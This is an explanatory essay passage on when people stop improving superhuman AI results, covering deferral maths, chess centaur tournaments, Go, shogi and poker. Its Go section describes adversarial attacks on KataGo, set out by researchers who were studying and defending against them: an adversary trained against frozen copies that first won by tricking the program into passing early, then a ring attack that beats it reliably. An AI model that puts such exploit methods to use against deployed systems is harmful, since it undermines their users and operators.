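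Information that only one party has can help even if neither party could decide alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. A warning from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, too low to justify a risky treatment. If they rely on separate evidence and both give a warning, the chance is 83 per cent.

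If two warnings rely on the same evidence, the second adds much less, and people often fail to notice this. A doctor may read an X-ray, see that an AI reading the same X-ray agrees with her, and feel twice as sure. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and calculate how good an AI has to be before it does better without a person who makes it. This depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Suppose the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of 10 per cent, the AI's evidence has to be about 5.7 times as informative as the person's before the AI does better alone. With an overlap of 45 per cent, 1.5 times is enough. Above 75 per cent, the team is never the best choice, and the AI should take over as soon as its evidence is better than the person's.

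In this model, an ideal person would keep improving the result however strong the AI became, as long as she had useful information the AI lacked. But Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people working with AI if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. So an AI could pass a test of human obsolescence in a field where people still have useful knowledge, then fail it again after those people were trained to avoid double-counting.

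### Knowing when to step in

A person who steps in only when she is more confident than the AI can still lower performance, even if both are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a result that covers every fixed rule for turning two calibrated forecasts into a yes-or-no answer, including averaging them and following the more confident party. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, the team does worse than its less accurate member in some situations.

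A doctor might be 95 per cent sure of her diagnosis in each of 100 cases and be right in 95 of them, so her confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if the AI agrees with her in those 95 cases and disagrees in the other 5, she is wrong every time she overrides it. Her accuracy when she disagrees with the AI (q in the override formula) can be far lower than her overall accuracy.

Peng and colleagues found one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated person when she is completely certain. This suggests a modest role in which the AI decides and the person corrects only its obvious mistakes. A larger role requires more information, such as a record of who was right in past disagreements. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds in every situation, so a person's confidence can still be useful. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the simplest way of combining a person's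 label with a program's was right 63.6 per cent of the time for the most distorted photographs. Adding the person's rating of her confidence as low, medium or high raised this to 68.6 per cent.

### Delay and attention

Even a person who defers every time can lower performance if deferring takes time. Suppose a person must approve each trade made by an AI that buys and sells electricity. If 1 per cent of the good offers expire while she reads them, the team loses those trades even if she never overrides the AI. If L is the loss from these delays, the formula becomes C = f(q − a) − L, and full deference gives −L instead of zero. The deferral argument holds only if she can hand over control before the work starts.

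A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* proposed accounting for costs by asking how best to split a budget of $1,000 between people and AI. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. The deferral argument still applies to the budget as a whole. Spending nothing on people is always an option, so a team can do worse than the AI alone only if someone insists on spending part of the budget on a person.

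As the AI improves, a reviewer has to spend more time and attention to find each mistake. If checking an answer takes three minutes and the AI errs once in 100 answers, she needs about five hours to find one mistake. If it errs once in 1,000, she needs about 50 hours and has to stay alert through 999 right answers to notice the wrong one.

### What a usable definition must specify

A definition based on people adding nothing is therefore incomplete until it specifies which people. Choosing the best experts in a field is not enough, because skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the work, and the people who do best alone may not be the ones who add most to an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language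 models. Even in the group whose solo ability they could measure best, at least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they did alone.

The definition also has to specify what training these people have had. People who first use the AI on the day of the test won't have the kind of record that Peng and colleagues found necessary, such as months of working with it and seeing who was right each time they and the AI disagreed.

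The way people and an AI work together can matter as much as who the people are. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov made this point about teams of players and engines. In a second dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people saw an AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply. They got only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain available from always choosing the better answer, and they did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong. In the first dataset, people could converse with the AI, and they did better than they had alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The tasks and models differed, so conversation may not explain the whole difference, but people who could only receive advice may not have had a real chance to help.

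The override formula can't fully describe such conversations, because they can produce an answer that neither party had at the start. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this, and defines complementarity only relative to a stated procedure, task and set of data. The large groups in DeepMind's definition need more specification because, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, a group's result depends on who takes part, in what order they work and how the group combines their answers.

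Finally, the definition needs a time limit. Suppose a reviewer has 800 answers to check at three minutes each, and eight of them are wrong. In one hour she can read 20 and will probably find no mistakes. In 40 hours she can read them all and, if she is good enough to correct all eight mistakes, raise the score by 1 point. The AI alone should get the same 40 hours, since it might use them to find the mistakes itself.

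## What happened when people and chess engines played together?

Chess has the longest record of people trying to improve the results of machines that could already beat them. Tournament records from a few years around 2005 support the popular story that, after computers overtook people in 1997, a person with a computer remained stronger than either alone, even if the person was an average player. The records don't support it for the years when people repeated it most. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) repeats much of the story to argue for human-machine teams in military simulations, citing a book by Garry Kasparov for the claim that fairly weak players with computers could outperform top grandmasters.

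### From Deep Blue to León

Kasparov played two six-game matches against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, winning 4–2 in February 1996 and losing 3½–2½ in May 1997. According to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), the 1997 match was the first that a machine won against a world champion under standard tournament conditions. Deep Blue won by one point, so the match didn't show that computers were much stronger than the best people.

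In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran a modern version of the engine Stockfish on a desktop processor from the mid-1990s and estimated its Elo rating at about 3300. Kasparov's was just under 2800. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger one will score, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 200 predicts about 75 per cent of the points, and a gap of 500 about 95 per cent. Better software alone would therefore have been enough to beat Kasparov easily on an ordinary computer of his time.

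After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player uses an engine but makes the final decision. He called it advanced chess, and players later called a team of a person and an engine a centaur. He first played it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had the engine Fritz 5 and an hour per game. A player in advanced chess typically thinks of a plan, has the engine check it for blunders, and chooses a move.

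The match ended 3–3. By Kasparov's account, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. Giving both players the same engine may have removed much of his advantage, since it could catch tactical mistakes for either of them, although ten games are too few to be sure.

León couldn't show whether people improved the engine's play, because no engine took part alone. Each game set one human-AI team against another.

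### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

Freestyle chess allows "help in any conceivable form" (ChessBase, 2007), so an entrant can be a person, an engine playing alone, or any combination of people and computers. Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced it with a tournament of very fast games in August 2004. From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* sponsored eight larger tournaments, the PAL/CSS series.

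Two amateurs from New England, playing as ZackS, won the first freestyle chess tournament in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. The amateurs used three computers. According to *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, a forum post from the time, the computers ran four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger), and in the final the amateurs beat a grandmaster and his strong partner, who also had computers.

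Hydra, a chess computer in Abu Dhabi and the strongest machine in the field, had two entries running on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware. Both failed to reach the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. According to the forum post, every other team running engines without strong human help also went out early. Hydra lost to teams whose members were far weaker than Michael Adams, Britain's top grandmaster, yet ChessBase (2005) reported that later that month it led Adams 2½–½ halfway through a six-game match.

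Hydra did no better against Arno Nickel, a Berlin publisher whose rating in ordinary chess has never exceeded 2128. Nickel is a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other their moves and can spend days on each one. In a match that lasted many months, he won two games against Hydra and drew the third. Three games are weak evidence, however. If two equal players were as likely to draw a game as to win or lose it, each would have about a 15 per cent chance of doing at least as well as Nickel over three games.

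Kasparov concluded that process mattered more than strength. He argued that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat both a strong machine and a strong player who had a machine but a worse way of working. Later research supports part of this. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found no correspondence between how the same people did in human tournaments and in freestyle tournaments. Riedl and Weidmann's data on exam-style questions provide similar evidence.

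However, we can't tell from the amateurs' victory how much their judgment contributed. They had four engines to compare, and a simple program might also have gained something by comparing them. To measure the human contribution, C, someone would have had to enter the same four engines on the same three computers with a fixed rule for choosing between them.

The engines look more important in the later tournaments. The second tournament is at best a doubtful example of Shoresh and Loewenstein's claim that centaurs consistently took first place in the series. Its winner in April 2006 was Zor-Champ, a team that ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) described as "driven by the program Hydra". Vasik Rajlich came second using Rybka, an engine he had written. His team won the third tournament, as ChessBase (2006) reported, and he also won the sixth. An engine's author knows its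 weaknesses unusually well and may have a newer version than anyone else. In three of the eight tournaments, the winner therefore had a special connection to one of the strongest engines in the world, which makes it hard to credit those victories to human help.

Expensive hardware was not decisive either. One Danish finalist, a mathematician rated 2163, played alone using a dual-core computer that he considered below average by then, and he knew of another finalist whose computer was worse.

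### What the people contributed

An engine proposes a move and scores it in units of a pawn. The people in a centaur team had to decide when to trust that score. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) cites accounts that the best teams used several programs and didn't automatically play any program's first choice. They looked for moves that fitted their own plans. If two engines disagreed, a person who had watched both play hundreds of games might know that one overrated attacks and the other underrated certain endgames. Centaur players said in interviews and chess magazines that knowing such differences was an important part of their success.

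People also decided which moves the engines should analyze. An engine playing alone examines moves by its own rules and divides its time by a formula. A person can have it spend an hour on a move that it rejected after a second. The American correspondence player Jon Edwards describes a case in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Before a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, he found a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece when an engine searched only a short way ahead. Taking the piece would have been a mistake, though, because of a bishop capture four moves later. Edwards calls his move "human inspired and computer confirmed". He won the game, and a month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

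Players also won by steering the game towards positions that engines misjudged. In an earlier game, Edwards reached a position where engines of the time rated castling best because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. But that endgame was a draw, since the opponent could set up a dark-square blockade that the extra pawn couldn't break. Edwards moved a rook instead, leading to a different endgame that he judged winning, and he won 56 moves later. The engines couldn't search far enough to distinguish the two endgames, but Edwards could reason about the difference without calculating every move.

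In both examples, Edwards could accept the engine's advice for most of the game, and a small number of good overrides was enough.

### How good were the teams' moves?

Tournament places depend on a handful of games, so Regan and colleagues looked at the moves. They used a method from Regan and Haworth (2011), *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, which estimates a player's rating from the quality of their moves rather than their results. A strong engine assigns a value to every reasonable move in a position. If the highest-rated move would leave White 0.40 pawns ahead and White plays one that leaves them 0.25 ahead, the error is 0.15. A statistical model then finds the Elo rating at which a player would typically make such choices.

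The team sample was 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS tournaments, held in 2007 and 2008. For comparison, Regan and colleagues used 84 games that seven of the strongest engines of the same period played against each other without people. They added 90 games from a 2013 engine championship.

| Games | Number of games | Rating from all moves (2σ range) | Rating from the first 60 turns (2σ range) |
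|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Human-AI teams, 2007–08 | 129 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

Across all moves, the teams played 121 rating points better than the engines of their day, which would earn them about two-thirds of the points in a match. This is the best measurement of how much people added to the engines' play. It is more convincing than the story about the two amateurs because it covers many teams and thousands of moves.

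The teams' lead shrinks to 56 rating points when the comparison stops at move 60, equivalent to scoring about 58 per cent of the points in a match. Games between engines lasted much longer than games between teams, and the engines' late moves lowered their rating. The remaining lead is a little over two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Some of the teams' advantage may not have come from people. The engines in the comparison each ran on one core of an ordinary personal computer, while a freestyle team could use several computers and several programs. A fair comparison would give the engines alone the same equipment. Using an engine as the judge is also a problem, because if a person found a move that was too deep for the engine to evaluate correctly, the method would count it as an error. The first problem would overstate what people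 contributed and the second would understate it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Regan and colleagues also found a difference in style. Their model estimates how often a player of a given strength would pick the judge's top move in a set of positions. The figure is high when positions are forcing, meaning that only one move avoids trouble or keeps an advantage. For a player rated 3050, it was 65.0 per cent in the teams' games and 59.5 per cent in the engines' games. Teams brought games to a crisis sooner, while engines alone tended to wait and keep their options open. Forcing play may have helped the teams reach positions that suited them, or it may have been a human habit that the engines were strong enough to withstand.

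### When did people stop helping?

By 2013, engines alone played at about the level that teams had reached five years earlier, as the table shows. This doesn't settle whether people could still help, since a person could have used the 2013 engines too. But Regan and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of a freestyle tournament that the chess server InfinityChess held from February to April 2014. They found that people still made the games more forcing, but this time they found no improvement in overall quality compared with the engines of the day playing alone.

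In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written at length about freestyle chess, was among those who already found it hard to see a major advantage for centaurs. In 2017, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur finished third. One tournament doesn't prove that people had become useless, but the result differed sharply from 2005, when engines without strong human help were eliminated early.

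Kasparov disagreed. In an interview with Cowen published in May 2017, during the Ultimate Challenge tour, he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the strongest computers. A year later, the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. That claim roughly fits the summer of 2005. By 2018, such a pair would have been at a serious disadvantage against the best engine on the best hardware, unless the player simply accepted the moves of an equally good engine.

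So in games lasting a few hours, the human contribution probably fell to about zero between 2008 and 2014, and the 2017 result fits this. Arbital's guess that human advice stopped helping in about 2016 is close, though perhaps a little late. People could still improve engines' play for somewhere between 11 and 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. The period is shorter if counted from around 2006, when engines could reliably beat any person.

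People may have been able to improve on engines' play for longer in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players have days to look for something the engine has missed. Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in October 2022, wrote the next year that it had been possible "just two years ago" to overcome the available hardware and software. He attributes the change to engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions. He thinks the main remaining hope for people is slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked, where a plan can take dozens of moves to show its value. He tried this in the championship, but it failed because his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess.

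Edwards's own title shows how little room people had to improve on the engines. He finished with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from an opponent's clerical error. An engine playing alone wouldn't have made that error, so in that game the human weakened the opponent's play. When one human-AI team beats another in correspondence chess, the win doesn't by itself show that people still help, because the winner may have improved on the engine's moves or the loser may have played worse than an engine would have alone.

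### Why draws hide small differences

Most games at this level now end in draws. Draws have become more common as play has improved, even without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 per cent of the games in the first world championship match in 1886 were decisive, against fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The shift towards draws has gone much further in correspondence chess.

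| Event | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5th world championship final | 1965–68 | Hans Berliner won with 12 more wins than losses |
| 32nd world championship final | 2020–22 | Edwards won with 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd world championship final | 2022–25 | 126 draws in 136 games; the other 10 ended because a player died |
| Many tournaments as of November 2025 | 2025 | About 98 per cent draws |

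*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd final and calls it "perhaps paradoxical". Ten players shared the title because each drew every game except the one against Alexander Dronov, the former champion who died during the event. No one won a game by playing better chess. The 98 per cent figure comes from *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

Draws were becoming more common before neural-network engines arrived. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, wrote an open letter about their steady rise five years before Stockfish adopted a neural network. According to a post in the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, the draw rate among the strongest players is above 95 per cent, in a sample of more than 14,000 games, and the problem was already serious before the new engines. Most of Edwards's chances of winning had gone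 before these engines came, though he may be right that they ended them.

It is tempting to conclude from all these draws that people add nothing. But a small edge would be almost invisible. Suppose a human-AI team plays against the same engine alone, wins 3 per cent of the games, loses 2 per cent and draws the rest. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The team gains an average of 0.01 per game, while the variance of the result is 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0499. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the edge (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none (its significance level). The number of games needed is

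n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0499 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900.

If there were no draws and the ratio of wins to losses stayed the same, the team would win 60 per cent of its games, and about 190 games would be enough.

A player in a 17-person world championship final has 16 games. The team in this example would have a 44 per cent chance of drawing all of them, and would need about 244 finals to play 3,900 games. The last final took nearly three years. Researchers could collect the games faster by having 100 teams play 39 games each against the engine, but they would be measuring the average team and might miss an unusually good one.

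No number of correspondence games can directly show whether people improve on an engine's play, because both sides use engines. Every win for one team is a loss for another, so the average score across all teams is always half a point per game, whether people help, do harm or make no difference. Only games against engines playing alone can show the human contribution, and those became rare after freestyle chess declined.

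Correspondence players have the more practical problem of deciding who has won a tournament. In November 2025, Nickel organized 78 games among 13 players to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, a draw with equal material usually scores 2–2, and a draw that ends with one side ahead in material scores 3–1 in that side's favor. This would show differences that the usual scoring hides, but it also changes the aim of the game, since the player with less material is sometimes closer to winning. A team could be better at collecting 3–1 draws without being better at chess.

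### Nothing to add, or nothing to gain?

Strong players have believed since the nineteenth century that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but nobody has worked through all the positions to confirm it. If those players are right, and a modern engine with days to think practically never makes a losing mistake, then no partner can improve its results against an equally good opponent. Even with a perfect player's help, the engine would still draw every game, so C would be zero.

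Chess has the same ceiling as tic-tac-toe, except that we can't be certain how close the engines are to it. A run of draws between engine users could therefore mean either that people know nothing useful that the engine lacks, or that they know something that no longer changes the result.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to make the task harder for the engine. Organizers of engine championships start games from unbalanced openings, where one side already has an advantage and the result is in doubt, because otherwise too many games would be draws. A researcher could test centaurs the same way, with the team and the engine alone each playing both sides of every opening. If the team still gained nothing, the draw ceiling would be a much less plausible explanation. Giving the engine less time per move would also leave more room for improvement, but the results would then be weaker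 evidence about the engine at full strength.

Even with chess programs that no human player could beat, the choice of positions could decide whether a person can improve the result. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention collections of peculiar chess problems that superhuman programs have difficulty solving even though people can reason out the solution. Some involve fortresses, arrangements of pieces that the stronger side can't break into however large its advantage. A person would improve the result in a test made up of such problems, but probably not in a test of ordinary games. Computers have also worked out the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, and a person can't improve on the tables of those results.

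### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein built an artificial version of freestyle chess to find out why it is so hard to help a stronger partner. Maia, a program trained only on human games to imitate people, stood in for the human. They used the version that plays like a strong club player rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, a neural-network engine that had learned only by playing itself. Both played without searching ahead, which makes Leela far weaker than usual. In each position, the two programs each proposed a move, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

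In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. One manager was a strong chess engine that evaluated both proposed moves and chose the better one. Another was a neural network. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein had it play on from each disagreement twice, once with Maia's move and once with Leela's, and used the results to teach it which partner to trust in which kind of position. It saw only the board, not the proposed moves. A third manager, the oracle, played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent before choosing.

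| Who chooses between the moves | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Leela plays alone | 35% |
| Maia plays alone | 40% |
| Expert engine, shallow search | 48% |
| Expert engine, best result | 50% |
| Trained manager | 54% |
| Oracle | 80% |

Every manager in the last four rows beat both players. At its deepest setting, the expert would have won 94 per cent of the points if it had played the games itself, but choosing between the two players' proposals raised the team to only about 50 per cent. This is probably because it rated each move as though it would play the rest of the game. A brilliant attacking move is a poor choice if the players can't continue the attack well. The trained manager had less knowledge of chess but more of its players, and it did better. This gives some support to Kasparov's view that a good process can matter more than strength.

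Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, each time against a stronger opponent. When the gap between the partners was smallest, both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, but neither did with the two larger gaps. The oracle still made large gains, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia could still improve the team's play, but only in a few important positions that the other managers couldn't recognize.

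That looks a lot like what happened to centaurs, the teams of people and chess engines, and it would explain how people could stop helping in practice while they still had useful knowledge.

The oracle's 80 per cent is not a realistic target for a human partner, though, because the oracle had its opponent's exact replies in advance, which no real player has. Part of its gain came from that information rather than from choosing well between Maia and Leela. The experiment also involved no people, and Maia matches human moves a little over half the time. A manager who can only pick one of two moves also has fewer options than Edwards, who could have an engine examine his own idea for as long as he liked.

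### Chess players after the centaurs

Today the help mostly goes from engines to people. Markoš (2026) writes in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, a commentary in the Czech magazine Respekt, that chess players now hardly look for answers themselves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, describes work in which people use an engine to learn concepts that don't appear in human games and later apply them without it. The people become better players but the engine doesn't get stronger, so this kind of cooperation leaves C at zero.

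In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself "the first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". He remains optimistic about AI and argues that people can enjoy its benefits without giving up the habits of thought that democracy needs. People still compete at chess although machines play it better, so his joke about losing his job is not quite right even for chess. Correspondence players still compete even though their engines choose most of the moves. Tani found only 15 qualified players willing to enter the 34th world final, instead of the usual 17, and doubted that there would be enough for the 35th. But the ICCF's tournaments for players seeking titles had 1,086 entrants in 2024, about 6 per cent more than the year before.

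## Do Go, poker and other games show the same pattern?

Chess players kept improving engines' play for years after engines overtook them, but draws then made it hard to see whether people still contributed anything. Other games differ in how they handle draws, luck and hidden information, so comparing them with chess can show which parts of this pattern are specific to chess.

Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta and his colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers took 18 years to complete the proof, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. A program that follows the proof never loses, so no partner can improve its results against an opponent that also makes no mistakes.

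A person could still improve a perfect program's results against weaker opponents. Several moves may all preserve the draw, and the proof doesn't show which of them a particular opponent is likely to answer badly. Someone who knows that the opponent dislikes crowded positions could choose a move that leads to one, and turn some draws into wins without risking a loss.

### How quickly programs left Go players behind

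Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. White receives compensation for moving second, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws, which in chess hide small differences between players.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, 3–0 in May 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, won 89–11 against the version that had beaten Ke, a gap of about 360 Elo points. The version that no professional could beat was therefore still well short of perfect play, so if people couldn't improve its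 play, the reason was not that it had reached a ceiling, as in checkers.

At the event where Ke lost, two other professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, played each other, each with AlphaGo as his partner. On each side, the person and the program took turns choosing a move. Lian's side won. As in Kasparov's match in León, both sides paired a person with the same program, so the game couldn't show whether the professionals helped. Each professional also had to choose half of his side's moves, so he couldn't defer to AlphaGo when its move would have been better. Under that rule, a much weaker partner will almost certainly make his side play worse, even if his advice would have been useful. In another game at the event, five professionals played AlphaGo as a team, consulting each other, and lost.

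Go has no record comparable to the freestyle chess tournaments, so nobody can date the end of useful human help with the same confidence. The period when people could still help was probably short, perhaps a year or two, because the programs improved so quickly. Lee still won a game in 2016. By early 2019, a prototype of Facebook AI's program ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players (Facebook AI, 2019).

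Cheating provides some informal evidence about what happens when people consult a Go program now. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive player and blogger tuesdaybornwhale describes meeting cheaters online who believe they are still choosing their own moves but nearly always play the program's first suggestion. These cheaters are amateurs who had reason to be lazy, so their habits don't show what a diligent professional could add to the program's play.

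### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In late 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Until then, it had seemed that people had nothing left to add at Go.

KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could check the output of KataGo's neural network for any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The training used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

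The first adversary won on a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time, but only if KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained again.

The second adversary found a real mistake in KataGo's play. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of continuations a program examines before it moves. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any person, but it lost 97 per cent of its games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, it still lost 72 per cent.

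The adversary plays Go very badly. The team's page *Human games* shows that Tony Wang, a researcher on the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, although the adversary was at some disadvantage because it chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the ring strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. The same strategy also works against several other programs, including ELF OpenGo, an earlier version of which never lost a game to top professionals.

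### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. A few of its games against itself, at first fewer than one in 1,000, started from such positions. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether these versions would also hold up against an adversary trained against them, and tried two defences of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

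In one, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary to beat their version of KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat the adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they used a different kind of neural network. They report that Wu had suggested KataGo's network judged whether a group was safe by a local method that broke down for large groups. They therefore built a program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, and trained it from the beginning.

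| Program under attack | Visits per move | Best ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different adversary, so the percentages do not precisely rank the defences. All three kinds of defence failed, though training on the attacks made KataGo harder to beat. The ring attacks look much alike to people, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to another. Pelrine could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.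 That attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but fewer when it searched more deeply.

By August 2026, the famous version of the trick no longer worked. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, that the most obvious attacks are "sort of patched", but he fully expects that many others exist. This fits the findings of Tseng and colleagues, who needed little computing power to defend a program against any attack they already knew about. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending, so how many weaknesses remain depends on how hard people look for them.

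### Average case or worst case?

The weakness started an argument about whether the strongest Go programs should be called superhuman. The 2023 forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that they probably shouldn't, because strong human players could beat them. But KataGo would still have beaten every professional who played normally. In Arbital's terms, it was strongly superhuman but not efficient, because people could see some of its mistakes.

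How much a person could add to KataGo in 2022 depends on its opponents. Suppose KataGo wins every ordinary game but only 5 per cent of games against opponents who use the ring attack. Its helper knows nothing about Go except how to recognize a ring in danger, but that is enough to save every game KataGo would have lost. She raises its win rate against attackers by 95 percentage points. If one opponent in 1,000 is an attacker, she raises its overall win rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and she would cancel that gain if she needlessly spoiled one ordinary game in 1,000.

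DeepMind's human-obsolescence definition relies on an average, so the finding depends on which games are counted. A tester who used ordinary games would have correctly reported that people made virtually no difference, while one who looked for the worst case would have correctly reported that a beginner could greatly change the results.

Averages are especially misleading when opponents can choose to exploit a weakness. A program that identifies plants may rarely meet its blind spot, because nobody is picking plants to trigger it. But once a Go player learns of the ring attack, they can try it in every game, so the average from last year's games no longer predicts this year's. The same is true of work such as guarding a computer network, where someone benefits from finding the mistake.

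A strict worst-case test has the opposite fault, because almost nothing would pass it. Any program short of perfection probably has some position where someone could improve its move. Tseng and colleagues use more practical standards. One requires that nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a person would not commit. Another requires that training an adversary to beat it reliably takes a large amount of computing power. A definition of superintelligence could similarly set how much effort testers must spend looking for tasks where people help. Without such a requirement, KataGo would have gone from passing to failing in 2022 although the program had not changed.

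People deserve only part of the credit for exposing this weakness. A program found the attack, and people learned it by studying the program's games. A second program with the right training could also have guarded KataGo in place of the human helper. But people contributed an understanding of the mistake that carried over from one ring to the next, which none of the programs had acquired.

### Shogi and poker

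In shogi, or Japanese chess, a program has also defeated a reigning champion. Ponanza won both of its games in 2017 against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin, one of the game's most prestigious titles. The result doesn't show whether Sato could have improved Ponanza's play. Shogi would be a better game than chess for testing this, because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which keeps more pieces in play and makes draws rare.

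Poker differs more, because players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only with good hands reveals them by betting, so a good strategy has to mix its actions unpredictably. With two players, there is a strategy that can't lose on average whatever the opponent does. In 2017 the program Libratus, which approximated such a strategy, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

A strategy that never loses on average may still win less than another strategy would against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anybody. If the opponent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. A human adviser who noticed the opponent's habit could therefore improve the player's results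 by suggesting paper. But if the opponent caught on and switched to scissors, a player who kept following that advice would lose every round.

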